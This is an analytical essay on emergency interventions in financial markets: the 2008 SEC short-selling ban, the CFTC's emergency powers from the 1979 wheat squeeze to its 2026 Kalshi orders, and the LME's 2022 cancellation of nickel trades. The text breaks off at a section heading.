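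Bartl and colleagues suggest that investors used options to get around the ban. Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz had earlier found that trading in options on financial stocks did not change much during the ban, which gives some reason to doubt this. Companies with options are also usually larger, so size may explain part of the difference.

The study's comparison group is another weakness. The sample included 549 companies under the ban but only 82 others, because the ban covered most of the industry. The largest and most exposed banks were also at the centre of the crisis, and comparison companies of similar size and debt may not have faced the same bad news. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the ban protected the companies that mattered most, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

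Research on later European bans points in a similar direction. In *Short Selling Bans and Bank Stability*, Beber and colleagues (2021) conclude that bans during the European debt crisis that began in 2010 destabilised the banks they covered, even after allowing for regulators' tendency to ban short sales of banks already in trouble. The most vulnerable banks' estimated probability of default rose sharply. Luiz Félix and colleagues (2016) found that under the 2011 bans, options prices implied a lower chance that banks would crash together, but a higher chance of a sudden jump in an individual bank's share price. The lower chance of a joint crash is the best evidence that a ban can achieve part of its purpose, since regulators most fear a crash that spreads between banks.

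### Was calm worth the cost?

Cox changed his mind within three months. In December 2008 he told Reuters that, given what the SEC had since learned, it would not impose the ban again because "the costs appear to outweigh the benefits". 24/7 Wall St.'s *SEC's Cox Looks Back In Anger* (2008) also quotes his warning that it might take years to understand the effects fully. Wrightson's *Christopher Cox* (2008) reproduces a Washington Post interview in which he called the ban the biggest mistake of his time at the SEC.

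Cox told the Post that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had pressed him to act, believing that financial institutions could fail at once and that there would be "nothing left to save". In the same interview he took pride in the SEC's "not changing the rules willy-nilly", although that month it had imposed a ban overnight and rewritten parts of it three days later. One of the SEC's commissioners later said in a speech that the ban's benefits "did not materialize but the costs clearly did".

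The best defence of the ban is that Lehman Brothers had just failed, and officials feared another large failure, which could have cost far more than a few weeks of expensive trading. Wider spreads are easy to measure, but no one can observe whether the ban kept lenders from abandoning Morgan Stanley. The ban may also have given Congress time to pass the rescue. 24/7 Wall St. suggested that the heads of Morgan Stanley and Citigroup might have believed the ban saved their companies.

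This defence justifies a costly precaution only if the precaution makes disaster less likely. The studies of crash risk suggest that the ban may have done nothing for the largest banks, or made them more fragile. Investors can also take a sudden ban as a sign that officials expect the worst. The ban did not protect every bank. Washington Mutual collapsed while it was in force and Wachovia had to arrange an emergency sale, as critics pointed out at the time in the Los Angeles Times' *SEC rethinks shorting rules*.

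The officials' decision on 18 September is easier to defend than the extension on 2 October. On the first night they had little information and feared an immediate collapse. Two weeks later, the SEC had ten days of trading records that already showed the wider spreads. It could have published that evidence and explained why it still thought the ban was worthwhile, or kept the ban only for the firms on the July list.

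### Later bans

Regulators have continued to disagree about short-selling bans. An EU regulation that took effect in November 2012 replaced differing national rules with a common framework, but national authorities still made different choices under it. When Covid-19 caused share prices to fall sharply in March 2020, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Austria and Greece restricted short selling until 18 May, but Germany did not.

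The failure of several US regional banks in 2023 led to calls for a new ban on short selling. Supporters argued, much as in 2008, that some banks' share prices had fallen for reasons unrelated to their prospects. SEC Chair Gary Gensler ruled out a ban in May, saying that similar restrictions had not worked, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Isn't Considering Short-Selling Ban* (2023).

South Korea banned short selling across its stock market in November 2023 for a different reason. Its regulators had found that foreign investment banks were making illegal naked short sales. They planned to lift the ban in June 2024, then extended it to the end of March 2025 so that the exchange and large investors could build electronic systems to detect such sales. Short selling resumed on 31 March 2025.

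Officials could test the detection system before lifting the ban, much as systems in New York were tested on a Saturday in 2001 before trading resumed. But reaching that point took almost 17 months, and in the meantime the ban also stopped investors who had always borrowed their shares first.

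## Intervening in a futures market under the CFTC's emergency power

In 2008 the SEC stopped one kind of trade but left prices to the market. Under Section 8a(9) of the Commodity Exchange Act, the main federal statute on futures, the CFTC can go further and make an exchange change the terms of contracts that traders already hold, or settle them at a price the CFTC has fixed. It used this power four times between 1976 and 1980 to stop or limit trading. In July 2026 it used the power again, this time to order an exchange to keep trades in force.

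### What Section 8a(9) allows

The CFTC may act whenever it has "reason to believe" that an emergency exists. It does not have to show that anyone broke the law. The Act recognises three kinds of emergency:

- actual or threatened manipulation or cornering of a market, where a corner means gaining enough control over supply to dictate the price
- an act of the United States or a foreign government that affects a commodity
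- any other major market disturbance that prevents prices from accurately reflecting supply and demand

The definition is broad, and its last part is hard to apply because nobody can observe the price that supply and demand ought to produce. When Congress created the CFTC in 1974, the Senate's agriculture committee thought the House had defined an emergency too loosely. It also wanted the CFTC to decide, before acting, that the emergency would hurt the market more than the remedy would. According to the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1979), negotiators from the two chambers kept a narrower definition but dropped the comparison of harms because the CFTC might be unable to make it at the start of an emergency.

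The law lets the CFTC decide which remedy to use. The table draws on *A review of the CFTC's emergency powers*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, and on the orders the CFTC issued in the 1970s.

| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Higher margin | Traders must deposit more cash, which pushes those with large positions to reduce them |
| Position limits | No trader may hold more than a set number of contracts, including contracts bought before the order |
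| Liquidation-only trading | Traders may close existing positions but not open new ones |
| Extra time | The exchange postpones the contract's expiry or the deadline for delivery |
| Forced settlement | The exchange ends open contracts, at a fixed price if the CFTC sets one |
| Suspension | All trading in the contract stops |

Section 8a(9) sets no time limit on these actions. Unlike an SEC emergency order, a CFTC order can last as long as the CFTC believes the emergency continues.

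The CFTC gives its orders to the exchange, which then applies them to traders. Under current regulations, an exchange's board can also declare an emergency itself and change the exchange's rules at once. The exchange must file the change with the CFTC beforehand if practicable, and otherwise within 24 hours of putting it into effect. The CFTC can then suspend the new rule for up to 90 days during a review. In most emergencies, the exchange can act first, and the CFTC needs its own power only if the exchange fails to act or acts wrongly.

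### Four interventions, 1976 to 1980

Three of the four early cases involved a contract close to expiry. A trader who has agreed to buy is "long", and one who has agreed to sell is "short". Most traders get out before expiry by making the opposite trade, but anyone still short at the end must deliver the goods.

Suppose sellers have promised 3 million bushels of wheat and the approved warehouses hold 1 million. Sellers who can't deliver can only get out of their contracts by buying them back from traders on the long side. If four traders hold nearly all the long positions, they can demand almost any price, a situation known as a squeeze. In practice the shortage is a little less severe, because a buyer who receives wheat can resell it, and the same bushels can then satisfy a second contract.

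The House Committee on Agriculture's *Futures Trading Act of 1982* (1982), a report on a bill to amend the Act, describes all four interventions.

| Date | Market | Problem | What the CFTC ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1976 | Maine potatoes, New York | Concentrated long positions and too few rail cars to make deliveries | 100% margin and liquidation-only trading |
| November 1977 | Coffee, New York | Traders under investigation held contracts for much more coffee than sellers could deliver | Liquidation in stages, on a set schedule |
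| March 1979 | Wheat, Chicago | Four traders held most of the long positions | Suspension, then settlement at a fixed price |
| January 1980 | Wheat, corn, oats and soybean products, on four exchanges | President Jimmy Carter banned grain sales to the Soviet Union | Two-day suspension |

A 100% margin means a trader must put up the full value of the contract instead of a small deposit. On a contract worth $10,000, someone who had deposited $1,000 would have to deposit another $9,000 or close the position. The measure puts the most pressure on traders whose positions are large compared with their cash.

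The exchanges did not all cooperate. The CFTC had told the New York Mercantile Exchange about the potato problem and suggested that it act. The CFTC intervened only when the exchange did not. The coffee exchange agreed that there was an emergency and worked out the response with the CFTC, which suspected several coffee-producing countries of using the futures market to hold up world prices.

The grain suspension of 1980 was different because no trader had done anything suspicious. The embargo cancelled sales of about 17 million metric tons, and the Department of Agriculture had not yet announced the measures it was preparing to compensate farmers. The CFTC expected prices to fall too far if traders had to react to the embargo before they knew about the compensation. In effect, it ordered a news-pending halt for a whole group of crops, and the halt could end once the department announced the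 measures.

### The March 1979 wheat contract

The 1978 crop of soft red wheat was very small, and bad weather and a shortage of transport kept wheat from reaching Chicago. Trouble began with the December contract on the Chicago Board of Trade. Four days before it expired, two traders from one firm held more than 60% of the long positions, and the price rose 25 cents a bushel in the last three days.

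The March contract seemed to be going the same way. With four trading days left, four traders, including the two from December, held 87% of the long positions. They had agreed to buy more than three times as much wheat as sellers could deliver. Some of the wheat in the warehouses was of the wrong variety or grade, or already belonged to commercial users. One of the four had also obtained a court order that stopped the exchange from forcing a reduction in that trader's position.

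#### Four days in March

On Thursday 15 March the CFTC ordered the exchange to suspend trading in the contract for one day. The CFTC found a major market disturbance, caused by the shortage of transport and storage, and a threatened manipulation or corner. The exchange obeyed, and the two sides spent Friday discussing what to do next.

On Friday afternoon the exchange declared an emergency under its own rules and proposed a milder plan. On the remaining days traders could close positions but not open new ones, though anyone with wheat to deliver could still sell. The CFTC thought the plan inadequate, probably because it did not make the four traders reduce their positions. A trader who already holds most of a contract can squeeze the sellers without buying more.

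The two sides also argued about what the exchange would say in public. Its president told the CFTC that the true reason for the plan was the trading day lost to the CFTC's suspension. The CFTC called this reason unacceptable, so the exchange's order instead cited "various factors", which would have given later reviewers almost no basis for judging the decision.

That evening the CFTC ended trading in the contract. Sellers could still deliver wheat until the normal deadline and receive Thursday's closing settlement price for it. The exchange would settle any positions still open on 30 March at the same price. If a seller had agreed to deliver at $3.40 a bushel and Thursday's price was $3.60, the seller could settle the contract by paying 20 cents a bushel, or $1,000 on 5,000 bushels, no matter what the four traders demanded.

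Fixing the price removes a squeezer's bargaining power, but it also preserves any distortion already in the price. If the four traders had pushed the price up by Thursday, the order would have let them keep that gain. The order also denied everyone else three days in which the price might have moved in their favor.

The exchange sued on Saturday. At a hearing on Sunday it called five witnesses, whose evidence tended to show there was no emergency. The CFTC called no witnesses because it maintained that no court could review its order. Judge John Grady found no evidence of an emergency and blocked the order. On Monday an appeals panel refused to restore the order while the CFTC appealed, noting that the CFTC had offered nothing to support its finding of an emergency.

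#### Was there an emergency?

Trading resumed on Monday, and the contract expired on Wednesday after only small price changes. This outcome is the closest thing to a test of the CFTC's judgment, and it counts against the order to end trading. The danger may still have been real, because by then a regulator, an exchange and a federal judge were watching the four traders, which made a squeeze much riskier for them than a week earlier.

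Richard Heifner, an economist at the Department of Agriculture, studied the episode for the House committee. Some of the evidence suggested a squeeze. Wheat for March cost 36¼ cents more than wheat for May, which was highly unusual. The March price had risen on 15 March with little or no change in wheat prices elsewhere, and the price of actual wheat fell after trading in the contract ended. But the March price had been higher earlier in the month and had moved gradually. Exchange officers had also seen the big traders offering to sell at only a quarter of a cent above the market, which was inconsistent with a squeeze.

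The committee concluded that the evidence of distortion "was not very strong", and found no solid evidence that the four were acting together. It still thought some emergency action was justified, because the four could have controlled the price in the last few days. That reason supports limiting their positions more than it supports closing the market. Heifner recommended giving the CFTC explicit emergency power to impose such limits.

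### Why the court refused to review the order

The contract had expired by the time the Seventh Circuit decided the appeal on 12 September 1979. The judges ruled anyway, for much the same reasons the Supreme Court had given in *Sloan* a year earlier. The SEC lost in *Sloan* because it had exceeded a limit in the statute, but the CFTC won because, in the Seventh Circuit's view, Congress had left the decision to the CFTC.

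The court started from a presumption that people can challenge what agencies do, and looked for clear evidence that Congress wanted an exception. It found four kinds:

- *The wording.* The statute depends on what the Commission has reason to believe and what is necessary in its judgment. In the court's view, Judge Grady had replaced the Commission's belief with his own.
- *The rest of the Act.* Congress expressly provided for court review when the CFTC brings proceedings against someone for breaking the law. It added the emergency power for situations that those slower procedures could not handle, including some in which nobody had broken the law.
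- *The nature of an emergency.* Futures prices can change quickly and events are hard to foresee, so a power to act in an emergency suggests that Congress meant to leave the decision to the agency.
- *The history.* Congress wanted an expert commission that could act swiftly, and the court thought that review would defeat this purpose.

The exchange had a good reply, which was that Congress had deliberately narrowed the definition of an emergency and a court could check whether the facts fitted it. The judges answered that Congress had not defined manipulation or a corner, and that recognising one takes expertise. This is a reason for judges to be cautious about overruling the CFTC. It is a weaker reason for not asking to see its evidence, particularly when the CFTC had presented none. (English courts took a less extreme approach to the London Metal Exchange's cancellation of nickel trades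 in 2022, reviewing the decision but giving the exchange wide latitude.)

Even under this ruling, as the CFTC conceded, a court could still hear a claim that the agency had violated the Constitution, acted in bad faith or plainly exceeded its statutory authority. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 1980.

#### The 1982 amendment

The futures industry asked Congress to restore court review. The House Committee on Agriculture wanted to prevent abuse of the emergency power without letting litigation delay an urgent order, and Congress allowed limited review. Only a federal court of appeals can hear a challenge, and it must rely on the information the CFTC had when it acted. The limits on putting an order on hold are the same as those for the SEC's emergency orders.

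Under these rules, the Board of Trade could not have called five witnesses before a single judge on a Sunday. An appeals court would have examined the information behind the CFTC's order, so the CFTC could not have won by staying silent. The amendment also confirmed that the CFTC can set emergency margins and apply position limits to contracts that traders bought in good faith before the order, and both powers would have been useful against the four wheat traders.

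### Decisions not to intervene

The CFTC has often declined to use the power, even when prices were moving violently. The first important case came in March 1980. Two brothers, Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, had built enormous positions in silver as its price rose from about $11 an ounce to more than $50 (Le Riche and Randall, 2026, *CFTC Stays Kalshi Emergency Rule, Directs Exchange to Honor Trades*). When the Hunts missed a margin call on 27 March, the market collapsed. The next day the CFTC considered suspending silver futures and decided against it.

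In 2012 a group of senators blamed speculators for a rise in oil prices and pressed the CFTC to intervene, but its chairman, Gary Gensler, refused. A high price can reflect scarce supply or fear of war, and consumers' dislike of a price does not make it an emergency under the Act.

A harder case came in April 2020, when the price of an expiring US crude oil contract fell below zero, meaning that sellers were paying others to take it. Demand for oil had collapsed during the Covid-19 pandemic, and storage space was running out. Reed Smith reports that the CFTC and the exchanges considered emergency action but concluded that the market had priced the contracts correctly under the conditions. A negative price can be accurate when the holder of a contract has nowhere to store the oil.

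These refusals kept the power within its legal test, which is whether the market is working, not whether its result is welcome. They also meant that probably no CFTC official in 2026 had experience using it.

### The Kalshi orders of 2026

Kalshi runs a prediction market, where people trade contracts on events such as elections and football games. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The CFTC has regulated Kalshi as an exchange since November 2020. The agency considers the contracts to be swaps, a type of derivative over which federal law gives it exclusive jurisdiction, but many states consider the sports contracts unlicensed gambling.

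#### Michigan: an order not to cancel trades

On 29 June 2026, Michigan judge Rosemarie Aquilina ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts to people in the state. In a letter on 6 July, the court said that some existing trades must also be "voided, cancelled and refunded". *After Michigan Court Orders Kalshi To Void Trades* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that these were trades between Michigan residents and Kalshi's own market-making business.

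On Sunday 12 July, Kalshi filed an emergency rule with the CFTC. Under the rule, Kalshi would sell the affected customers' positions at the market price and make up any loss itself. A customer who had paid $40 for contracts now worth $30 would get $30 from the sale and $10 from Kalshi. If the contracts were worth $55, the customer would get $55.

Two days later the CFTC suspended the rule and directed Kalshi to honour the trades. It set out its reasons in the CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026):

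- If a state court could cancel completed trades, traders would worry that any trade might come undone later, and prices would start to include that risk.
- State courts could apply the same reasoning to ordinary futures and options, not only to event contracts.
- Traders may hold related positions that depend on the cancelled ones, so the disturbance could spread to other exchanges.

Kalshi had said that few positions were affected and that it could afford the cost. The CFTC replied that forced liquidation of "even one executed trade risks market distortions".

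The order came too late, as Kalshi had already unwound the trades to comply with the Michigan court, according to Robert DeNault, the company's head of enforcement, in News From The States' *Federal agency intervenes in Michigan's legal fight over Kalshi sports contracts* (2026). He complained of being "put in an impossible position" between a state court and a federal regulator.

#### New York: an order to stay open

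New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Manhattan-based Kalshi on 31 July. The state sought at least $36 billion and a temporary restraining order that would have stopped Kalshi from offering any event contracts nationwide, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Uses Emergency Authority to Keep Kalshi Trading* (2026). Kalshi told the CFTC the next day that this threatened its ability to meet its federal obligations.

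On 11 August the CFTC declared another emergency and ordered that Kalshi "shall continue to perform its functions as an exchange". According to *CFTC Orders Kalshi to Stay Open as New York Seeks $36 Billion* (Chmiel, 2026), the CFTC argued that a sudden closure could force Kalshi to liquidate open positions and send a rush of trading to its rivals. It also argued that even the threat of closure could distort prices, because traders would pay less for a contract if a court might shut the exchange that listed it.

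The CFTC gave the example of a trader who uses a Kalshi contract on Bitcoin's year-end price as part of a wider strategy. A trader who owns Bitcoin, for instance, might buy a contract that pays out if its price falls. If Kalshi then had to liquidate the contract, the trader would still own the Bitcoin but would lose the protection. Closing any market at short notice can harm traders in this way, and option holders suffered something similar in September 2001.

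#### The case against the orders

State officials object mainly that the CFTC is protecting a gambling business from laws that apply to everyone else. A spokesman for Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, said that Kalshi should have to follow Michigan law like any other company there. New York requires a licence for sports betting and sets a minimum age of 21 for betting by phone, but Kalshi let people aged 18 to 20 trade sports contracts. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, argues that a company cannot escape consumer protection laws by calling wagers financial instruments.

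The wording of Section 8a(9) also raises doubts. It covers acts of the United States or a foreign government but doesn't mention acts of a state, so the CFTC had to rely on the category of other major market disturbances. The section expressly covers threatened manipulations and corners, but it has no such wording for other disturbances, which must be of a kind that "prevents" accurate pricing. In August, New York had only asked for a restraining order. Section 12(k) explicitly covers threatened disruption, so Congress knew how to write such a rule.

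The section also refers to orderly trading in a "futures contract", but the CFTC says Kalshi's contracts are swaps. Reed Smith pointed out this gap before the Kalshi dispute. Congress did not specifically extend the emergency power to swaps when it gave the CFTC authority over them, although another part of the Act may do so by implication.

The CFTC gave little evidence in its July order. Kalshi had described its market-making business as a tiny share of its sports trading. In its findings, the CFTC predicted what traders might come to fear but cited no unusual prices or trading. In 1979 it could at least point to four traders who held 87% of the long positions.

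Le Riche and Randall offer a better argument for the CFTC. A Kalshi contract can pass through several owners, so it is unclear who should get a refund if a court voids the original trade. A bet with a bookmaker is simple to cancel because it involves only two parties. This would be a serious objection to cancelling every Michigan trade, but it is weaker when Kalshi's own affiliate was on the other side and Kalshi had offered to cover the losses.

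When the CFTC declared a state's lawsuit an emergency, it was also ruling on a dispute to which it was a party. It had already sued nine states, including New York, to defend its jurisdiction over prediction markets.

Since 1982, courts have been able to review the CFTC's finding of an emergency. The July order quotes the 1979 decision to say that they cannot, and Le Riche and Randall repeat the point. Michigan or New York could ask a federal court of appeals to review the orders, and the CFTC would have to defend them on the information it had at the time.

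### What courts have done since

Courts disagree about who regulates sports contracts. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey, reasoning that state enforcement would obstruct the federal system, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Third Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction in Favor of Kalshi*. On 28 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected key parts of that reasoning in a separate case. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts*, Manatt expects the conflict to make Supreme Court review much more likely.

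In July, a federal judge in New York refused to protect Kalshi from the state's gambling laws, and Kalshi appealed. Law360's *Kalshi Uses CFTC Order To Build Case For NY Shield* reported that, the day after the CFTC's August order, Kalshi cited the order as proof that it needed protection. The argument was somewhat circular, since the CFTC had declared the emergency after Kalshi notified it of one.

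Kalshi also tried to move the state's lawsuit to federal court. Judge Vernon Broderick refused on 20 November, and James immediately asked a state judge, Melissa Crane, for a restraining order. ABC News' *Administration tries to intervene after Kalshi is threatened with restraining order* (2026) reports that the CFTC's lawyers then asked another federal judge, Lorna Schofield, in an emergency telephone hearing to stop Crane from ruling. The CFTC could instead have told Kalshi to rely on the August order and ignore the state court. Its lawyers said a restraining order would shut Kalshi down across the country. The state replied that there was "no evidence of market disruption", and Schofield denied the CFTC's request.

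The New York state court did not shut Kalshi down either, although the state had asked it to. The judge instead urged Kalshi to limit sports and culture bets by users under 21, according to *New York judge urges Kalshi compromise on under-21 sports bets* (Scannell, 2026). The two sides have until 30 November to reach a deal. The proposed limit was narrower than the remedy either the state or the CFTC had sought, and it directly addressed the harm to young customers that James had alleged.

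### When the power to stop becomes a power to forbid stopping

Section 8a(9) lets the CFTC order whatever it considers necessary "to maintain or restore orderly trading", without mentioning halts or suspensions. The CFTC used this power in 1979 to close a market against the exchange's wishes, and in 2026 to keep an exchange open against a state's wishes. Both readings are plausible, and a drafter who wants to give officials flexibility in an emergency will tend to use similar wording. For example, a law that let a regulator take any action necessary for the safe operation of AI agents could allow it to order a company not to pause them.

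An authority has good reasons to hold some power of this kind, because a badly planned stop can hurt people who depend on the system, and one local court may not see the effects elsewhere. But the CFTC had more limited options than ordering the whole exchange to carry on, as it did in August. It could have ordered Kalshi to let existing contracts run to their normal end while the courts decided whether it could sell new ones. That would have protected the Bitcoin trader's hedge and the certainty of completed trades, and it would have resembled the liquidation-only trading that the CFTC ordered for potatoes in 1976.

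An order to keep going also needs different safeguards from an order to stop. It has to arrive before the stop does, and the Michigan order did not. The authority that wanted the stop may also penalize the operator for obeying the order to continue. The statute could specify whose order an exchange must follow while a court resolves the conflict, but Section 8a(9) does not, so Kalshi had to choose which order to follow.

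## Halting late and cancelling trades in the London nickel market

When the CFTC told Kalshi to honour its trades in July 2026, it argued that cancelling even one could distort a market. The London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled a whole morning's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion, on 8 March 2022. The price had doubled in about five hours, and by the time the exchange halted trading, its managers feared that letting the trades stand would push several member firms into default. The English courts held that the cancellation was lawful, but the regulator later fined the exchange for its weak controls.

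The LME is the world's main centre for trading industrial metals. Its most active nickel contract is for delivery in three months, and buyers and sellers of nickel worldwide use that contract's price as a reference.

### Two days in March

The price of nickel was already rising because Russia, a large producer, had invaded Ukraine in February and traders expected sanctions. The High Court judgment *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (Swift and Bright, 2023) records that on Monday 7 March the price rose 69% (66% between official closing prices), nearly five times the largest one-day move of the previous 20 years. On Tuesday it doubled before most of the exchange's London staff had started work.

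| London time | Event | Nickel price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 1 a.m. | Electronic trading opens | Just under $30,000 |
| Monday, 4 p.m. | An LME committee decides against a price limit | About $48,000 |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | Official close | $48,078 |
| Tuesday, 1 a.m. | Electronic trading opens | Below $50,000 |
| Tuesday, 4:49 a.m. | Staff in Hong Kong switch off the price bands | $60,000 |
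| Tuesday, about 5:50 a.m. | Chief executive Matthew Chamberlain concludes that the market is disorderly | Above $70,000 |
| Tuesday, 6:08 a.m. | The price peaks | $101,365 |
| Tuesday, 8:15 a.m. | The LME suspends nickel trading | Above $80,000 |
| Tuesday, 12:05 p.m. | The LME cancels all trades made since midnight | No trading |

Neither the law nor the LME's rules define a disorderly market. Chamberlain asked whether the futures price had lost its connection with the value of physical nickel. On Monday he thought fear of sanctions explained the rise. On Tuesday he woke at about 5:30, looked at the price and could find no news to explain it.

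Almost two and a half hours then passed before the halt. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator that supervises the exchange, describes this period in its penalty decision, the *Final Notice* (2025). At 6:28 an LME board member told the FCA that the exchange was aiming to suspend trading at 8:00, before the first margin payments of the day fell due at 9:00. A later email proposed suspending trading only if the price was still up at least 20% at 7:30. The managers were working to the payment deadline, but each extra minute of trading added to the trades they would later cancel. Jane Street, one of the firms that sued, was still trading at 8:14.

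### The short squeeze and the margin calls

Several companies, the best known being the Chinese industrial group Tsingshan, had large short positions in nickel. As the price rose, margin calls pushed these companies to close their positions by buying, which drove the price higher still in what traders call a short squeeze.

The exchange could see only part of this because Tsingshan had built its position through private contracts with banks and brokers, outside the LME. A consultancy's review for the exchange later found that three of the ten largest short positions were entirely private and five were partly private. Each of the ten was spread across an average of five LME member firms, so no single firm could see the whole risk either.

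The danger still reached the LME, because brokers with private contracts often offset them by taking positions on the exchange. If the price rose from Monday's close of $48,078 a tonne to $80,000, a broker that was short 10,000 tonnes there would owe the clearing house another $319 million, whether or not its own client had paid.

At 7:24 on Tuesday, the clearing house's head of market risk circulated the total margin calls for all members at a nickel price of about $80,000 a tonne. They came to $19.75 billion, due by 9:00. Monday's calls had set a record at about $7 billion, and three firms had paid late. The clearing house now expected at least five members to default, and Chamberlain thought four others were at risk.

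When a member defaults, the clearing house takes over its positions and closes them. To close a short position it has to buy, which raises the price, increases everyone else's margin calls and may cause another default. Adrian Farnham, who ran the LME's clearing house, called this a "death spiral".

### Who was on duty overnight

From 1:00 to 7:30 a.m. London time, a team of usually two people, and sometimes only one, watched the electronic market from Hong Kong. They had telephone numbers for senior managers in Britain but little guidance on when to call. A manager told the FCA that the exchange had not wanted to be "prescriptive" with experienced staff.

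The exchange had trained the team to look for technical faults, mistyped orders, runaway trading programs and market abuse. It had not taught them that deliberate trades on a working system could also make a market disorderly. They thought their job was to make sure that anyone who really wanted to trade at the going price could.

No one briefed them on Monday night either. That afternoon a committee had discussed whether to limit the nickel price, and senior managers had told the FCA that they might suspend trading if the price kept rising. The London operations team's handover email mentioned none of this. It warned that the price might exceed the exchange's limits again and described how London had repeatedly switched those limits off.

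The Hong Kong team reported the rise by email, saying at 2:54 a.m. that nickel was up 12% and at 4:42 that it was up almost 25%. The messages went to mailboxes that nobody monitored overnight. Chamberlain found out because he happened to wake up and check the price.

A telephone call at 2:54 would have let the managers decide almost three hours earlier, when the price was near $54,000 and there were far fewer trades to reverse. They might still not have halted trading, since they had watched the price rise by two-thirds on Monday and decided that the market was orderly.

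### Switching off the price bands

The LME had two automatic limits, known as price bands. The dynamic band restricted the gap between one order and the next, and the wider static band restricted how far the price could move over a longer period. European rules, which the UK kept after Brexit, required electronic exchanges to have an automatic way to halt or slow trading when prices moved sharply.

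Before that Monday, the static band had never blocked a trade in any metal. When nickel hit it, the Hong Kong team widened it in steps from $2,350 to $6,000. On Tuesday traders telephoned and emailed to complain that the system was rejecting their orders. At 4:49 the team switched off both bands because it could not disable one without the other. In the next 79 minutes the price rose by $41,365. At one point, two consecutive trades eight seconds apart differed by $5,300.

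The team had not broken any written rule, because the LME had no policy on switching off the bands. Staff had switched them off during volatile trading since at least March 2021, and an internal report that October had warned of the risks. The exchange had never told the market that the static band existed. Outside consultants who reviewed its controls did not know about the band and concluded that the LME lacked an adequate way to restrain prices.

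The LME's most junior staff thus had more freedom to remove a safeguard than to use one. Two people in Hong Kong could disable the bands without asking anyone, but they needed a senior manager's approval to halt trading. The exchange's "Kill Switch" procedure for stopping the electronic market also required approval.

Managers could also have acted on Monday. The Shanghai Futures Exchange had automatically stopped nickel trading after a 12% rise, and the Hong Kong team asked colleagues in London whether the LME should do something similar, who replied that the LME did not use circuit breakers. That afternoon the committee rejected a price limit because it might block a genuine price change, would be hard to set up and needed more study. Most members also expected the price to fall. Their doubts were reasonable, but the middle of a crisis was a bad time to start designing a limit.

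### Why the LME cancelled the trades

The halt stopped new trades but left open what to do about those already made. At 9:00, Chamberlain, Farnham and at least 23 other executives met remotely and discussed four options.

| Option | The managers' view |
|---|---|
| Keep the trades and base margin on that morning's prices | Members would owe $19.75 billion, and several would probably default |
| Keep the trades and base margin on Monday's close | The clearing house would hold too little cash against trades made at up to $100,000 |
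| Keep the trades but change their prices | Traders would be bound to deals they had never agreed to |
| Cancel the trades | Some traders would lose their profits, but the margin calls would be manageable |

The second option was the most serious alternative. It would have required only about $570 million in extra margin according to the Court of Appeal, or $750 million according to the High Court. Farnham thought even this might cause defaults after Monday's heavy payments, although the firms that sued pointed out that he had no analysis to support this. His stronger objection was that if a member failed, the clearing house might owe compensation based on a price of $100,000 while holding deposits based on $48,000.

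The executives also had to choose which point to cancel trades from. None of them could identify when trading had become disorderly, so Chamberlain chose Monday's close, the last time he was confident that trading was orderly. This rule was simple, but it cancelled trades from the first hour, when the price was only a few percent above that close.

### Why cancelling is graver than halting

A halt prevents people from making new trades, while a cancellation undoes trades they have already made and may have relied on. Suppose a firm sold nickel on the LME at $80,000 a tonne and bought the same amount privately at $78,000, to lock in a profit of $2,000 a tonne. If the LME cancels the sale, the firm still has to pay $78,000 a tonne for nickel that may soon be worth far less, even though it had taken care to avoid that risk.

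Cancelling trades also shifts money from one group of traders to another. Those who had sold at the top lost a profit, and their buyers escaped a loss. The LME was making this choice about its own members and their clients. Freshfields' *Regulating regulators* (2025) points out that an exchange is regulated by the FCA and also regulates its own market. The LME is also a business, and its delay in halting trading had increased the number of trades at stake.

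By law, an exchange may halt trading after a significant price move over a short period, but it may cancel trades only in exceptional cases. In the Court of Appeal's 2024 ruling in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange*, Lord Justice Males held that an exchange must consider the two questions separately, since a good reason to halt trading does not automatically justify cancelling trades.

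### The lawsuits

Elliott, a group of US investment funds, had predicted in 2021 that the price of nickel would rise and bought options to buy it at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne. On Tuesday morning it sold nickel at the much higher market price. Elliott said the cancellation cost it about $456 million in profit, and Jane Street, a trading firm, put its loss at about $15 million, but neither objected to the halt itself.

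English law protects exchanges from most claims for damages over their regulatory decisions. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) notes an exception for human rights claims, so both firms argued that the LME had unlawfully taken their property as well as misused its powers. The High Court rejected their claims in November 2023, and Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024.

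#### Did the LME have the power?

The LME's rules let it cancel a trade where it "considers it appropriate". Elliott argued that a technical standard limited this power to cases where the exchange's systems had malfunctioned, and required the LME to publish a cancellation policy first. Males replied that the standard covered trading by algorithm, but Elliott had traded through the inter-office market, where brokers deal by telephone and other means. He thought it would be surprising if the LME could not use a power meant for exceptional events in a potential catastrophe, and that it might even be undesirable to define such events in advance.

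#### Should it have consulted the traders?

Several members who were worried about margin calls had contacted Chamberlain that morning, and at least one had urged him to cancel the trades. Elliott said it should have had a chance to argue against cancelling them. It first suggested that a remote meeting would not have to delay the decision, but eventually accepted that the process might take until the next day.

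Males thought an open meeting impractical because traders would not have wanted to discuss their positions or the risk of defaults in front of competitors, and because they were still trading other metals while the clearing house was short of margin. He also noted that the LME had warned in its suspension notice that it might reverse trades, almost four hours before announcing that it would. Elliott could not identify anything it might have said in that time that would have changed the result.

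The last point is the strongest. The four hours were less useful than they sound, because the executives' meeting ended at about 9:52, only an hour and a half after the notice. The notice also invited questions only from members, and Elliott was not one. The LME could at least have asked for short written comments by 9:00.

#### Was the decision rational?

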